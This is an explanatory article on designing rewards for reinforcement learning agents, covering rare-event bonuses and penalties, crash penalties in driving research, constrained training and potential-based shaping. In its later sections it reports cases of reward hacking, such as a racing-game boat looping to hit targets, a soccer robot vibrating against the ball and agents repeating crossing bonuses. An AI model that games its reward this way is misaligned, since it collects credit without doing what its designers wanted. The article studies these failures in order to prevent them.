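# Over-weighting of rare, salient events in reward design for learning agents

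## What is an event-based reward, and what does it mean to over-weight an event?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by numerical scores. The scores come from a reward function, which a person usually writes. Designers very often tie the reward to an event, such as a robot reaching its target, a car crashing or a temperature passing a limit. These events tend to be rare and their rewards large, so a single event can affect what the program learns to do more than thousands of ordinary moments. This is sometimes appropriate, but it can also make the program neglect everything else the designer wanted.

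### The basic terms

The learning program is the agent. At each time step it observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r. Its policy, π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and an episode is one complete run of the task. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a long survey of the field, defines the agent's goal as the largest expected sum of rewards. For tasks without a fixed end the usual sum is the discounted return:

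G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 that arrives forty steps from now counts for about 67.

The value of a state, V(s), is the return that the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. The agent has to estimate this number from experience. Temporal-difference learning corrects the estimate after every step:

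V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next state and η is the step size, a small number that sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the old estimate. The estimate moves in proportion to this error, so an error of 1,000 moves it a thousand times as far as an error of 1.

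Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters θ directly. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard rule for a complete attempt z that earns a total reward r(z):

∇J(θ) = E[r(z) · ∇log π(z)]

J is the expected reward, and ∇log π(z) is the change in the parameters that would make attempt z more probable. The formula scales this change by the attempt's reward, so, as in the temporal-difference update, larger rewards change the policy more. This scaling causes most of the problems with rare, large rewards.

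### Three ways to pay for an event

An agent receives an event-based reward only when a specified event happens, whereas a graded reward varies continuously with how good the outcome is. Event-based rewards differ in when the agent receives them, and these differences are easy to miss in code.

A threshold reward gives one fixed amount at each time step when a quantity is beyond a cut-off and another fixed amount, often zero, at each step when it is not. For example, a landlord might pay a caretaker one euro for every hour in which the building is warmer than 18 degrees. Robotics papers often use threshold rewards. *Learning by Playing* (2018) gives a reward of 1 on every step that the state is within a small distance ε of the goal and 0 on every other step. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the same rule as a cost, which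 is zero inside the tolerance and one outside it.

A crossing bonus rewards the agent each time the quantity passes the cut-off, but not for staying beyond it. For example, a fitness watch might award a badge whenever the wearer's pulse climbs past 130.

Other rewards come once, at the end of the episode. A driving test, for example, ends in a pass or a fail after forty minutes of driving. If the examiner fails everyone with more than fifteen faults, the test is also a threshold reward. *Aquatic Navigation* (2024), a benchmark in which an agent steers a rover past rocks and cave walls, has three such end-of-episode rewards: one for reaching the goal, one for a collision and one for running out of time.

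Applying all three schemes to the same building shows how much they differ. Suppose the cut-off is 18 degrees and the caretaker can produce either of two six-hour temperature records.

| Hourly temperatures | One euro per hour above 18 | One euro per upward crossing | One euro if above 18 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17, 19, 19, 19, 19, 19 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 17, 19, 17, 19, 17, 19 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

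The hourly scheme gives more reward to the steady building, the crossing bonus gives more to the one that keeps going cold, and the final reward is the same for both. All three designers could truthfully say they had rewarded "getting above 18 degrees".

The reward on ordinary steps matters too. *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations* (2023) gives a robot a positive reward when it completes its task and a negative one on every other step, so longer attempts receive a lower total reward. In episodes of fixed length, adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change which policy is best. But if the agent's actions can end the episode early, the constant can change the best policy, because a penalty on each step gives the agent a reason to do so, even in ways nobody wanted.

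### Two places where over-weighting arises

The true objective is what the designer wants, even if no one has written it down. Over-weighting an event means giving it more influence on the policy than the true objective warrants. This can happen in the reward function, if it assigns the event too large a reward or penalty. It can also happen during learning, if the reward function is correct but a few samples containing the event dominate the updates.

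A hypothetical warehouse cart can take a short aisle or a long one. The short aisle saves one euro a trip, but one trip in 10,000 ends in a collision that costs 1,000 euros. Collisions therefore cost ten cents a trip on average, so the short aisle is better by about 90 cents a trip.

Suppose the designer, to be on the safe side, sets the penalty in the reward function at 50,000. The average penalty becomes five euros a trip, and the long aisle now has the higher expected reward. No learning algorithm can correct this, because the long aisle is the best choice under this reward function, and a better algorithm will only find it more reliably.

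The cart can still go wrong when the penalty is restored to the correct value of 1,000. Suppose it has a collision in the short aisle when its estimates are 1 for that aisle and 0 for the long one, with a step size of 0.1. Each trip is a complete episode, so no next state enters the formula, and the error is −1,000 − 1 = −1,001. The estimate for the short aisle drops from 1 to −99.1, when the correct value is 0.90. It would take 44 uneventful trips through the short aisle to bring the estimate back above zero, but a cart that always picks the aisle with the higher estimate will never make them.

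The same arithmetic applies to policy gradients. Suppose a batch of 100 trips through the short aisle includes one collision. In the plain form of the rule, the 99 uneventful trips have a combined weight of 99, while the collision has a weight of −1,000, about ten times as large in magnitude. Over the long run, collisions should have only about a tenth of the weight of uneventful trips. The batch therefore overstates the collision a hundredfold, even though the reward function contains no mistake.

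Small samples can also lead an agent to underestimate a rare event. About nine in ten carts that make only 1,000 trips through the short aisle will have no collisions, so the risk will be missing from their estimates. Murphy similarly distinguishes a misspecified reward function, which an agent may maximise without doing what the user wanted, from a correct one that is hard to optimise. His example of the second is sparse reward, where nearly every state and action earns zero and the agent gets feedback only on the rare occasions when it reaches the goal. So a rare event with the correct reward value can have far too much influence on learning, or none, depending on whether it occurred in the sample.

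The two faults need different remedies. If the reward function assigns an event the wrong value, the reward function has to change, through a smaller penalty, another cut-off or perhaps a graded reward. Smaller learning steps or larger samples would not correct the value. If a few samples dominate the updates, the remedy is to change how the agent learns from them, and changing the reward can do harm. Suppose an engineer cuts the collision penalty from 1,000 to 10 because the updates are unstable. In an aisle where one trip in 500 ends in a collision, the real cost averages two euros a trip, and the cart should go the long way round. The reduced penalty makes that cost look like two cents, so the updates are steadier but the cart keeps using the aisle and crashing.

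In principle, comparing the expected rewards of the wanted and unwanted policies, calculated from the event's known frequency, helps locate the fault. If the unwanted policy has the higher expected reward, the fault is in the reward function. If the wanted policy has the higher expected reward but the agent still settles on the other, the learning process is the place to look. This check is harder in practice because people know the frequencies of rare events least well, and a real system can have both faults at once.

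Designers often add a second layer of reward. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) distinguishes the original reward, which comes with the task, from a designed reward, which a teacher or expert substitutes for it to speed up learning. One requirement is that any policy that is best under the designed reward is also best under the original. Potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change in some function of the state, meets this condition. But the condition only compares the designed reward with the original, so if the original sets the collision penalty at 50,000, a designed reward can meet it and still send the cart down the long aisle.

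### How thresholds and graded rewards are related

A short identity connects threshold rewards and graded rewards for any reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

Take a single outcome with reward r and ask, for every cut-off τ between 0 and 1, whether r exceeds τ. The answer is yes for every cut-off below r and no for the rest. Score each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and the area under the scores is exactly r. An outcome of 0.6, for instance, clears the lowest 60% of the cut-offs. Now average over everything that the policy might produce. The average score at a given cut-off is the probability that the reward exceeds it, which is the tail probability, and the average of r is the expected reward. Hence

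E[r] = ∫₀¹ P(r > τ) dτ

Ramasubramanian and colleagues use this identity as the starting point for their own training objective, which averages the logarithms of the tail probabilities instead.

Three outcomes are enough to check it. Let a policy earn 0.2 with probability 0.5, 0.6 with probability 0.3 and 1.0 with probability 0.2. The ordinary average is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.48. The tail probabilities give the same total:

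| Cut-offs | Width | Probability of exceeding them | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.48 |

A graded reward thus amounts to a combination of threshold rewards at every cut-off, all weighted equally, while a single threshold reward puts all its weight on one cut-off. If a threshold reward is 1 for outcomes above 0.7 and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the tail probability at 0.7, which is 0.2 for this policy, and the other entries in the table don't affect it. Between these extremes, a reward that rises in several steps spreads the weight over several cut-offs, and one that rises steeply in one region and gently elsewhere puts more weight on the cut-offs in the steep region.

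The identity lets us define over-weighting fairly exactly here. If the true objective is the graded one, a steady policy that earns 0.55 every time is better than the policy above, which earns 0.48 on average. The threshold reward at 0.7 reverses the order, 0 against 0.2, because the steady policy never clears the threshold. Cut-offs between 0.69 and 0.71 make up 2% of the scale in the true objective, but the threshold reward puts all its weight in that range. Ramasubramanian and colleagues note the same loss of information. A single threshold treats all rewards on one side of it as equal, so an attempt that has cleared it gains nothing from further improvement. Lowering the threshold makes success more common but doesn't fix this problem.

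A reward with a single cut-off is correct when the true objective is itself a step, such as whether a parachute opens. A graded reward would then give credit for near misses that are worth nothing.

### Why designers pay for events anyway

Designers reward events mostly because they are easy to detect. A bumper switch can register a collision, but scoring how well a robot moved through a room requires a theory of good movement. Devidze calls a binary reward, given only when the task meets its completion criteria, the easiest kind to specify. *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations* adds that such a reward reduces the need for expert knowledge and is much easier to implement in the real world. Events are also hard to dispute, since two people who disagree about whether a rover steered gracefully will usually agree about whether it hit a rock.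 And they are close to what people care about, such as whether the rover arrives intact.

Graded rewards have problems too. Good ones are hard to construct, according to *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019), which cites earlier work where sparse rewards, with a suitable learning algorithm, did better than badly shaped dense ones. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* warns that replacing a binary goal reward with one based on distance may create artificial local optima or bias the policy. For example, a robot that earns more reward the closer it gets to the goal may stop at the wall nearest the goal instead of going around through a door at the other end of the room.

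Binary rewards make learning so slow that Devidze thinks an agent often cannot learn from them in a practical amount of time. *Aquatic Navigation* accepts the slower learning and claims that sparse rewards are also more robust against reward hacking, meaning behaviour that collects the reward without doing what the designer wanted. That seems right for a reward given at the end of an episode for exactly what the designer wants, but it is much less convincing for rewards on events along the way. Devidze warns that rewarding hand-picked subgoals, which are also events, can mislead an agent into a worse policy. The caretaker's crossing bonus was also open to reward hacking, even though its thermometer was perfectly reliable.

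Even with the right event and a perfect sensor, the designer still has to choose the size of the reward or penalty. The rover's designer must set amounts for arrival, collision and timeout, and detecting a collision doesn't determine how many arrival rewards its penalty should cancel.

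## How large must a bonus or penalty be before a rare event decides the policy?

The size of a bonus tells us little until we know how far the agent can change its chance of getting it. Suppose policy A earns 100 per episode from ordinary work and meets a rare event with probability 0.001. Policy B earns only 50 but meets the event with probability 0.02. If the event pays a bonus b, A earns 100 + 0.001b on average and B earns 50 + 0.02b. The two are equal when

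b = (100 − 50) / (0.02 − 0.001) ≈ 2,632

This is the indifference point for the pair, and B is the better policy at any larger bonus. At a bonus of 3,000, an agent that maximises reward gives up half of its ordinary reward and gets nothing in return in 98 of 100 episodes.

The denominator is the difference in the event's probability between the two policies, so rarity doesn't matter by itself. If both policies met the event 2% of the time, a bonus of a million would add 20,000 to each one's expected return and wouldn't change which ranked higher, though a bonus that large can still disrupt learning. If B raised the probability only from 0.001 to 0.002, the indifference point would be 50,000. Delay also raises the indifference point. In the original example, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a bonus that arrives forty steps into the episode, it is about 3,900.

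The required size of the bonus or penalty also depends on which other policies are available to the agent. For example, there might also be a policy C that earns 90 and meets the event with probability 0.01.

| Bonus | A | C | B | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 101 | 100 | 70 | A |
| 2,000 | 102 | 110 | 90 | C |
| 5,000 | 105 | 140 | 150 | B |

C now replaces A as the best choice at about 1,111, and B replaces C only at 4,000. A designer who compared only A and B would get both switching points wrong.

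### Penalties, and the trouble with beginners

The same arithmetic applies to penalties, with the sign reversed. Suppose a car receives a reward of 1 for each kilometre it drives, 0 for standing still and a penalty of c for each crash. If it crashes once every d kilometres, its average reward is 1 − c/d per kilometre, so driving beats standing still only when d is greater than c. A designer who wants the car to stay parked unless it can average more than 5,000 kilometres between crashes therefore has to set the penalty at 5,000.

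That penalty is hopeless for a beginner, as the average earnings per kilometre show.

| Crash penalty | Crashes every 1 km | Crashes every 100 km | Crashes every 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.995 | almost 1 |
| 50 | −49 | 0.5 | 0.995 |
| 5,000 | −4,999 | −49 | 0.5 |

An untrained agent falls in the first column. With a penalty of 50 or 5,000, its best available option is to stand still, so it gets no practice. With a penalty of 0.5 it will drive and may improve, but that reward function favours driving even if the car crashes every kilometre.

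### What driving rewards implied in 2021

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues worked out what published reward functions implied about acceptable crash rates. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten closely, which took a good deal of correspondence because only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, end conditions and time step. They could test only nine because a collision appeared to be impossible in the other one.

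The first comparison was between a drive that goes well until a crash halfway and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher total. For example, the reward function published with the driving simulator CARLA gave 1 per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 for total collision damage. Over a one-kilometre route, crashing at the halfway point scored 501 and staying parked scored 0. In another of the seven, a collision subtracted 50, but a parked car ended on about −3,711 by the time limit, mostly because it was not moving at the desired speed.

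For the remaining two, Knox and colleagues calculated the indifference point. They looked for the success probability p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return G:

p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash) = G(parked)

At that point the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash. Adding the half trip that ends in the crash gives

kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

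One of the two reward functions was for crossing an intersection, a trip of about 20 metres. It gave 0.8 for a successful crossing, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for waiting until time ran out. Crossing and waiting are therefore equally good at p = 0.835, or about five safe crossings for each crash, which puts the indifference point at 0.11 kilometres per collision. For the other reward function, from LeTS-Drive, the indifference point was 1.02 kilometres. Its collision penalty was 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second, or about 2,300 at the car's average speed. This penalty deters collisions less than its size suggests, because each trip was only 40 metres long and a parked car lost 120 by the time limit.

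For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American 16- and 17-year-olds drive per police-reported collision, and adjusted the figure for the 37-fold higher risk of a legally drunk driver. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that for driving to score higher than staying parked. Under LeTS-Drive's, the strictest, driving would still score higher for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. Knox and colleagues call their human figures very rough bounds, and say that one of the nine reward functions, which came from a racing video game, should not be judged by road standards.

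The comparison measures the worst driving that a reward function still ranks above staying parked, and the trained agent may drive far better than that. Suppose a hurried driver covers 60 kilometres an hour and crashes every 1,000 kilometres, while a careful one covers 50 and crashes every 100,000. With a reward of 1 per kilometre, the crash penalty must exceed 1,000 before staying parked scores better than hurried driving. A penalty of about 168 is enough to make careful driving score better than hurried driving, because the careful driver gives up only 10 in reward per hour. If caution sacrifices little reward, a small penalty can still produce a cautious driver, provided that the agent manages to learn careful driving.

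Knox and colleagues consider the objection that a realistic penalty would leave a learning agent at a standstill. They answer that a designer could start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raise the collision weight gradually. In the second scheme, the true reward function is part of the task definition and has the right penalty throughout. Training uses a temporary reward with a much smaller collision weight, which increases as the agent improves. In the table above, this means moving down a row each time the driver moves one column to the right. Once the weight reaches its true value, the temporary reward no longer affects which policy is best. They did not test this proposal, and the timing looks delicate, because standing still becomes the better choice again if the designer raises the penalty to 50 while the agent still crashes every 40 kilometres.

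### Driving rewards since then

Fixed, hand-set collision penalties remained common. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, cite a dozen works that use one. They object that a fixed penalty is hard to interpret, because its effect depends on all the other rewards, and that it is the same for a low-speed scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. They recommend making the penalty depend on severity and adding a continuous penalty for risky driving.

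*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses a reward of 1.0 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.75 each for a collision and for leaving the road. Agents carry on after a collision, so one that hits another car once and then reaches its goal scores 0.25, while one that never moves scores 0. The reward therefore ranks a drive with a collision above not moving, the same fault that Knox and colleagues found with their first test in seven of the nine reward functions they checked.

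Other recent work trains a policy under a range of penalties instead of a single one. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) uses self-play, in which copies of one policy drive among each other in simulation. Each simulated car is assigned a collision coefficient C, drawn between 0 and 1, which the policy receives as an input. Hitting another vehicle at v metres per second incurs a penalty of C(1 + 0.1v), and reaching a waypoint earns 0.25. A collision at 10 metres per second therefore cancels the reward from eight waypoints, or roughly forty seconds of driving, when C = 1, but less than the reward from one waypoint when C = 0.1. The designer picks a value of C after training. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also randomises its reward coefficients in training and fixes them when the policy is in use.

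Sisask and colleagues randomise the coefficients to produce different kinds of driver. This may also help early in training, because cars with low coefficients still have an incentive to drive while they crash often.

A crash in these systems can also deprive the agent of future reward, so the penalty alone understates the total loss. Sisask and colleagues end a car's run after a collision if its coefficient is 0.5 or more. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* stops the offending car where it is. A car with eight waypoints ahead can lose up to 2 in future reward this way, as much as the penalty for a crash at 10 metres per second with C = 1.

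The indifference points are still very low. On a trip of eight waypoints at 10 metres per second, about 400 metres, with C = 1, success earns 2, a crash halfway earns −1 and staying parked earns 0, ignoring the small per-step rewards. The agent is then indifferent at p = 1/3, or about 0.4 kilometres per collision. Gigaflow, the earlier system whose reward terms Sisask and colleagues follow, reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. The two systems differ, but the gap is so wide that the indifference point is clearly a poor predictor of how a well-trained agent drives.

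However, Gigaflow's figure comes from traffic driven by its own policy. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained planners with a simple reward for goals, collisions and leaving the road. The planners almost never caused a collision among cars driven by the same kind of policy, but this did not hold in traffic that followed a different driving model. An event's probability depends on both the policy and its surroundings, so a penalty that was large enough in training may be too small elsewhere.

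Less successful agents still tend to travel very little or crash often. In the *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) experiments, an agent trained with a sparse collision penalty travelled an average of 14.18 metres per episode. Another, whose reward was a weighted sum of speed, collisions, lane position and smooth steering, was the fastest of the methods compared and had 2.71 collisions per kilometre. Both were baselines for the paper's own method, so nobody had much reason to tune them well.

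*Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) varied the reward weights one at a time. Raising the safety weight from 0.8 to 1.2 lowered the success rate, which the paper interprets as a sign of excessive caution. But lowering the progress weight also hurt performance, and lowering the vehicle stability weight hurt it most. If the designers had already tuned the original weights, almost any change would probably have made performance worse.

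A larger penalty also can't fix a badly defined event. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing a red stop line, but the line spanned only the lane entering the intersection. In about 16% of the 110 traffic-light violations they inspected, the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. Doubling the penalty would have increased the incentive to take this detour.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

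A designer who can't say what a crash should cost may still be able to say how many are tolerable. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, write the problem as

maximise V(π) subject to F(π) ≤ δ

where V is the expected reward, F is the probability of failure, with later failures discounted, and δ is the failure probability that the designer tolerates. The usual approach is to turn the limit back into a penalty:

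V(π) − λ(F(π) − δ)

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and it acts as the price of a failure. Training alternates between two steps. The agent improves its policy with the price at its current level, and then the program compares the failure rate with the limit and corrects the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + κ(F − δ))

With a step size κ of 10,000 and a failure-rate limit of 0.01, a failure rate of 0.05 raises the penalty by 400, and a rate of 0.004 lowers it by 60. The penalty settles only when the failure rate is at the limit, or when the rate is below the limit and the penalty has fallen to zero.

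A penalty that is adjusted to keep failures within a limit settles where the agent is indifferent between policies. Suppose a fast policy earns 100 and fails with probability 0.02, a careful one earns 50 and fails with probability 0.001, and the limit on the failure probability is 0.01. If the penalty is below 2,632, the agent picks the fast policy and exceeds the limit, so the penalty rises. Above 2,632, it picks the careful policy and the penalty falls. An agent that can mix the two will use the fast one about 47% of the time, which meets the limit exactly, while one that has to choose will keep switching between them. Real training adds noisy failure estimates and neural networks, and Wagener and colleagues report that methods that adjust the penalty in this way are numerically unstable and less robust than ordinary reinforcement learning.

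The multiplier also moves in the opposite direction to Knox and colleagues' schedule. The agent fails often early in training, so the penalty rises when it is most likely to make the agent stop moving. Once the agent stops, its failure rate falls to zero and the penalty shrinks until driving is worthwhile again. The agent isn't stuck permanently, but this cycle may waste a lot of training.

The designer still has to choose the tolerated failure probability δ, decide what counts as a failure and set the multiplier's step size. Choosing δ is better than choosing a penalty, because "one crash in 100,000 trips" means the same thing to an engineer and an insurer. But the method doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within the limit while it is learning. Wagener and colleagues therefore let a backup policy take over whenever the agent proposes a dangerous action. This sacrifices some performance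 if the best policy would itself have triggered the backup.

A fixed penalty can enforce a limit if it is large enough. Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, cite earlier work in which a penalty is equivalent to the limit if it exceeds the largest value the Lagrange multiplier would take. Nobody knows that value beforehand, and the agent may ignore the limit if the penalty is too small, while training becomes unstable if it is too large.

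For a system without noise, Ni and colleagues derive weights that are easier to find. Let α be the reward for arrival and τ the highest total running cost of any run by a policy that obeys the constraints. The penalty for a violation must exceed α, and the weight on running costs must be below α/τ. If the reward for arrival is 10 and the running cost never exceeds 200, any penalty above 10 works with any cost weight below 0.05. The total reward is then positive for every run that obeys the constraints and negative for every run that breaks them.

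These numbers are small because, without noise, an action either causes a violation or doesn't. The change in probability is 1, so the penalty only has to outweigh the reward at stake. If the same shortcut caused a violation once in 1,000 runs, the penalty would have to be about 1,000 times as large.

### An experiment with three end-of-episode penalties

*Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of penalising failure directly. Simulated agents fly over a field of sensors, collect all the data and continue to a final location, with a reward of −1 for each time step until they finish. Each scheme had 30 training runs, using ten random seeds for each of three sets of algorithm settings. Runs that failed to finish were counted as taking the maximum number of steps.

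| Penalty for ending without finishing | Mean steps to finish |
|---|---|
| One large fixed amount | 105.8 |
| "Lagrangian" penalty | 18.1 |
| None | 27.8 |

Agents trained with the large penalty did far worse than agents trained without it. The large penalty probably made learning harder rather than changing which policy is best, since the penalty for each time step already made finishing quickly the aim. A team that failed received the same large penalty whether it had almost finished or hardly begun. Early in training, when most attempts fail, the penalty therefore gave the agents little information about which failures were better.

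The best-performing penalty grew with the amount of data left behind and the time the agents still needed to reach their destination. Wu and colleagues call its weights Lagrange multipliers, but they describe choosing them "sufficiently large" and not updating them during training. Their result therefore supports scaling a penalty by how far the agent falls short. It is not evidence for adjusting the weights during training, because the experiment didn't compare a flat penalty with an adaptive one.

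### Tuning by trial and error

Designers mostly choose the size of a bonus or penalty by training an agent, watching it and changing the reward. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward function.

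In one study, 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly doctoral students, designed rewards for an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal was to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and thirst returned at random. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

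In the easier layouts, 83% of the submitted reward functions made the correct policy optimal. In the hardest layouts, with food and water in opposite corners, only 47% did. One participant reasoned that being hungry but not thirsty was fairly good and gave it a reward of 0.3 per step. The best policy was then to stand at the water and drink for the whole episode, because the rewards added up to about 60 over 200 steps. Most participants ranked the four conditions by how good each seemed and left out the multiplication by frequency used in the calculations above. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

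Many participants also fitted their rewards to one algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a version that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of these 15 replaced rewards between −0.1 and 1 with rewards between −5 and 100, and the score with one of the algorithms fell from 138,092 to 1,031.

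This count of 15 is a little harsh. Participants knew that the researchers would train their agent with the algorithm they had submitted, and the best agents won a bonus, so it was sensible to tailor the reward to that algorithm. In a separate computer experiment that avoids this problem, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The correlation between the rankings was only 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order. All these results come from one simple grid world, so the exact figures may not apply to cars or robots.

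A penalty found in this way suits a particular algorithm, discount factor and length of training, and it can't also be used to state how much risk is acceptable. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the value of an event outside the training process, by expressing every outcome in money. Deaths already have an official value, which the US Department of Transportation put at $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. At that value, a route that saves 58 cents a trip is worth taking only if it adds less than one death per 20 million trips.

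## Why do agents repeat a rewarded event, and how can shaping prevent it?

Even a sensible reward for an event causes problems if the agent can repeat the event at will. The indifference points in the last section were based on a fixed probability of the event per episode for each policy. But an agent that gets a bonus for crossing the cut-off can drop back below it and cross again as often as time allows.

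Suppose an agent receives 1 for every upward crossing and 10 for finishing its task, which ends the episode. It starts just below the cut-off and can cross on one step and return on the next. With a discount factor of 0.99, crossing on every second step is worth

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) = 1/0.0199 ≈ 50

Looping is therefore worth five times as much as finishing, even if the agent could finish immediately. A designer who expected one crossing per episode would have considered the bonus a tenth of the task's value.

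Each extra loop delays the finish by two steps, which reduces the value of finishing by 10 × 0.0199, or about 0.20. If the bonus is larger than that, one more loop is worthwhile, and afterwards the agent faces the same choice again, so it never finishes. The largest safe bonus depends heavily on the discount factor. At 0.9, looping forever with a bonus of 1 is worth 5.3, so that bonus is harmless. At 0.999 it is worth 500, and the bonus must stay below 0.02. An engineer who raises the discount factor to make an agent more far-sighted can therefore cause it to loop without changing the reward function.

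### A bicycle, a soccer robot and a boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. If the goal is far away, each lap of a circle with a 30-metre radius takes the agent about 60 metres closer to the goal and then about 60 metres back, and the reward function counted only the approach.

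Klassen (2016) quotes this result in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* and reduces the problem to a short corridor. Every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step in the right direction gives an extra 3. A step forward and a step back together give 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, the agent can always increase its total reward by making another loop before reaching the goal.

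The soccer case is closer to a pure crossing bonus. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described a robot rewarded for touching the ball. According to a later account in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate rapidly. Touching the ball is useful in soccer, but the robot could collect the reward again only after losing contact, so the reward also encouraged it to lose contact.

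OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, timing each lap to hit three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

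The same calculation applies to the crossing bonus and the bicycle. Let Φ(s) measure the agent's progress in state s, and suppose the bonus is the increase in Φ when Φ rises and zero when it falls. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, show that the bonuses collected around a closed loop, before discounting, equal half the total rise and fall in Φ. The loop ends where it began, so the rises equal the falls, and the bonus counts only the rises. If Φ is 1 above a cut-off and 0 below, each loop that crosses the cut-off once and returns earns 1. A smoother or more accurate measure of progress would not prevent this, because any loop on which Φ varies earns a bonus.

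### The shaping theorem

Ng and colleagues' remedy is to reward changes in Φ in both directions. They call Φ the potential, as in physics, and add the following shaping reward to each step:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that this addition does not change which policies are best. This holds for any potential that depends only on the state, even a poorly chosen one.

The proof adds up the shaping rewards along a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

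[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of every state between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, which is called telescoping. If the run never ends and Φ is bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀). This total depends only on the starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy from that state by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

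In the example, let Φ be 1 above the cut-off and 0 below.

| Step | Crossing bonus | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| From below to above | 1 | 0.99 |
| From above to below | 0 | −1 |
| Staying above | 0 | −0.01 |
| Staying below | 0 | 0 |

If the agent starts a loop below the cut-off, it earns 0.99 on the way up and −1 one step later, which is discounted to −0.99. The total is zero, however often the agent repeats the loop. The agent therefore finishes the task, which is still worth 10.

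Crossing once and staying above also earns nothing in the long run, because the penalties of 0.01 gradually cancel the 0.99. Shaping can only guide the agent towards something that the original reward already rewards, so a designer who wants the quantity to stay high must put that in the original reward, for example as a threshold reward.

With discounting, the claim that loops earn nothing is not quite true. A loop of L steps earns (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s₀), which is slightly positive if the potential is negative. With Φ(s₀) = −1, a two-step loop earns about 0.02. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, states that no cycle yields a net benefit, which is a little too strong here. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that single steps within a loop can also earn positive amounts. But the shaping rewards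 from that state add up to 1 whatever the agent does, so looping gives it no advantage over any other behaviour.

### Why other bonuses carry no such guarantee

Ng and colleagues also show a converse to the theorem, which people often overstate: any other kind of added reward may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". An MDP, or Markov decision process, formally describes a task by its states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor. The converse therefore concerns a designer who wants one bonus to be safe in every possible task. Other kinds of bonus may still be harmless in particular tasks.

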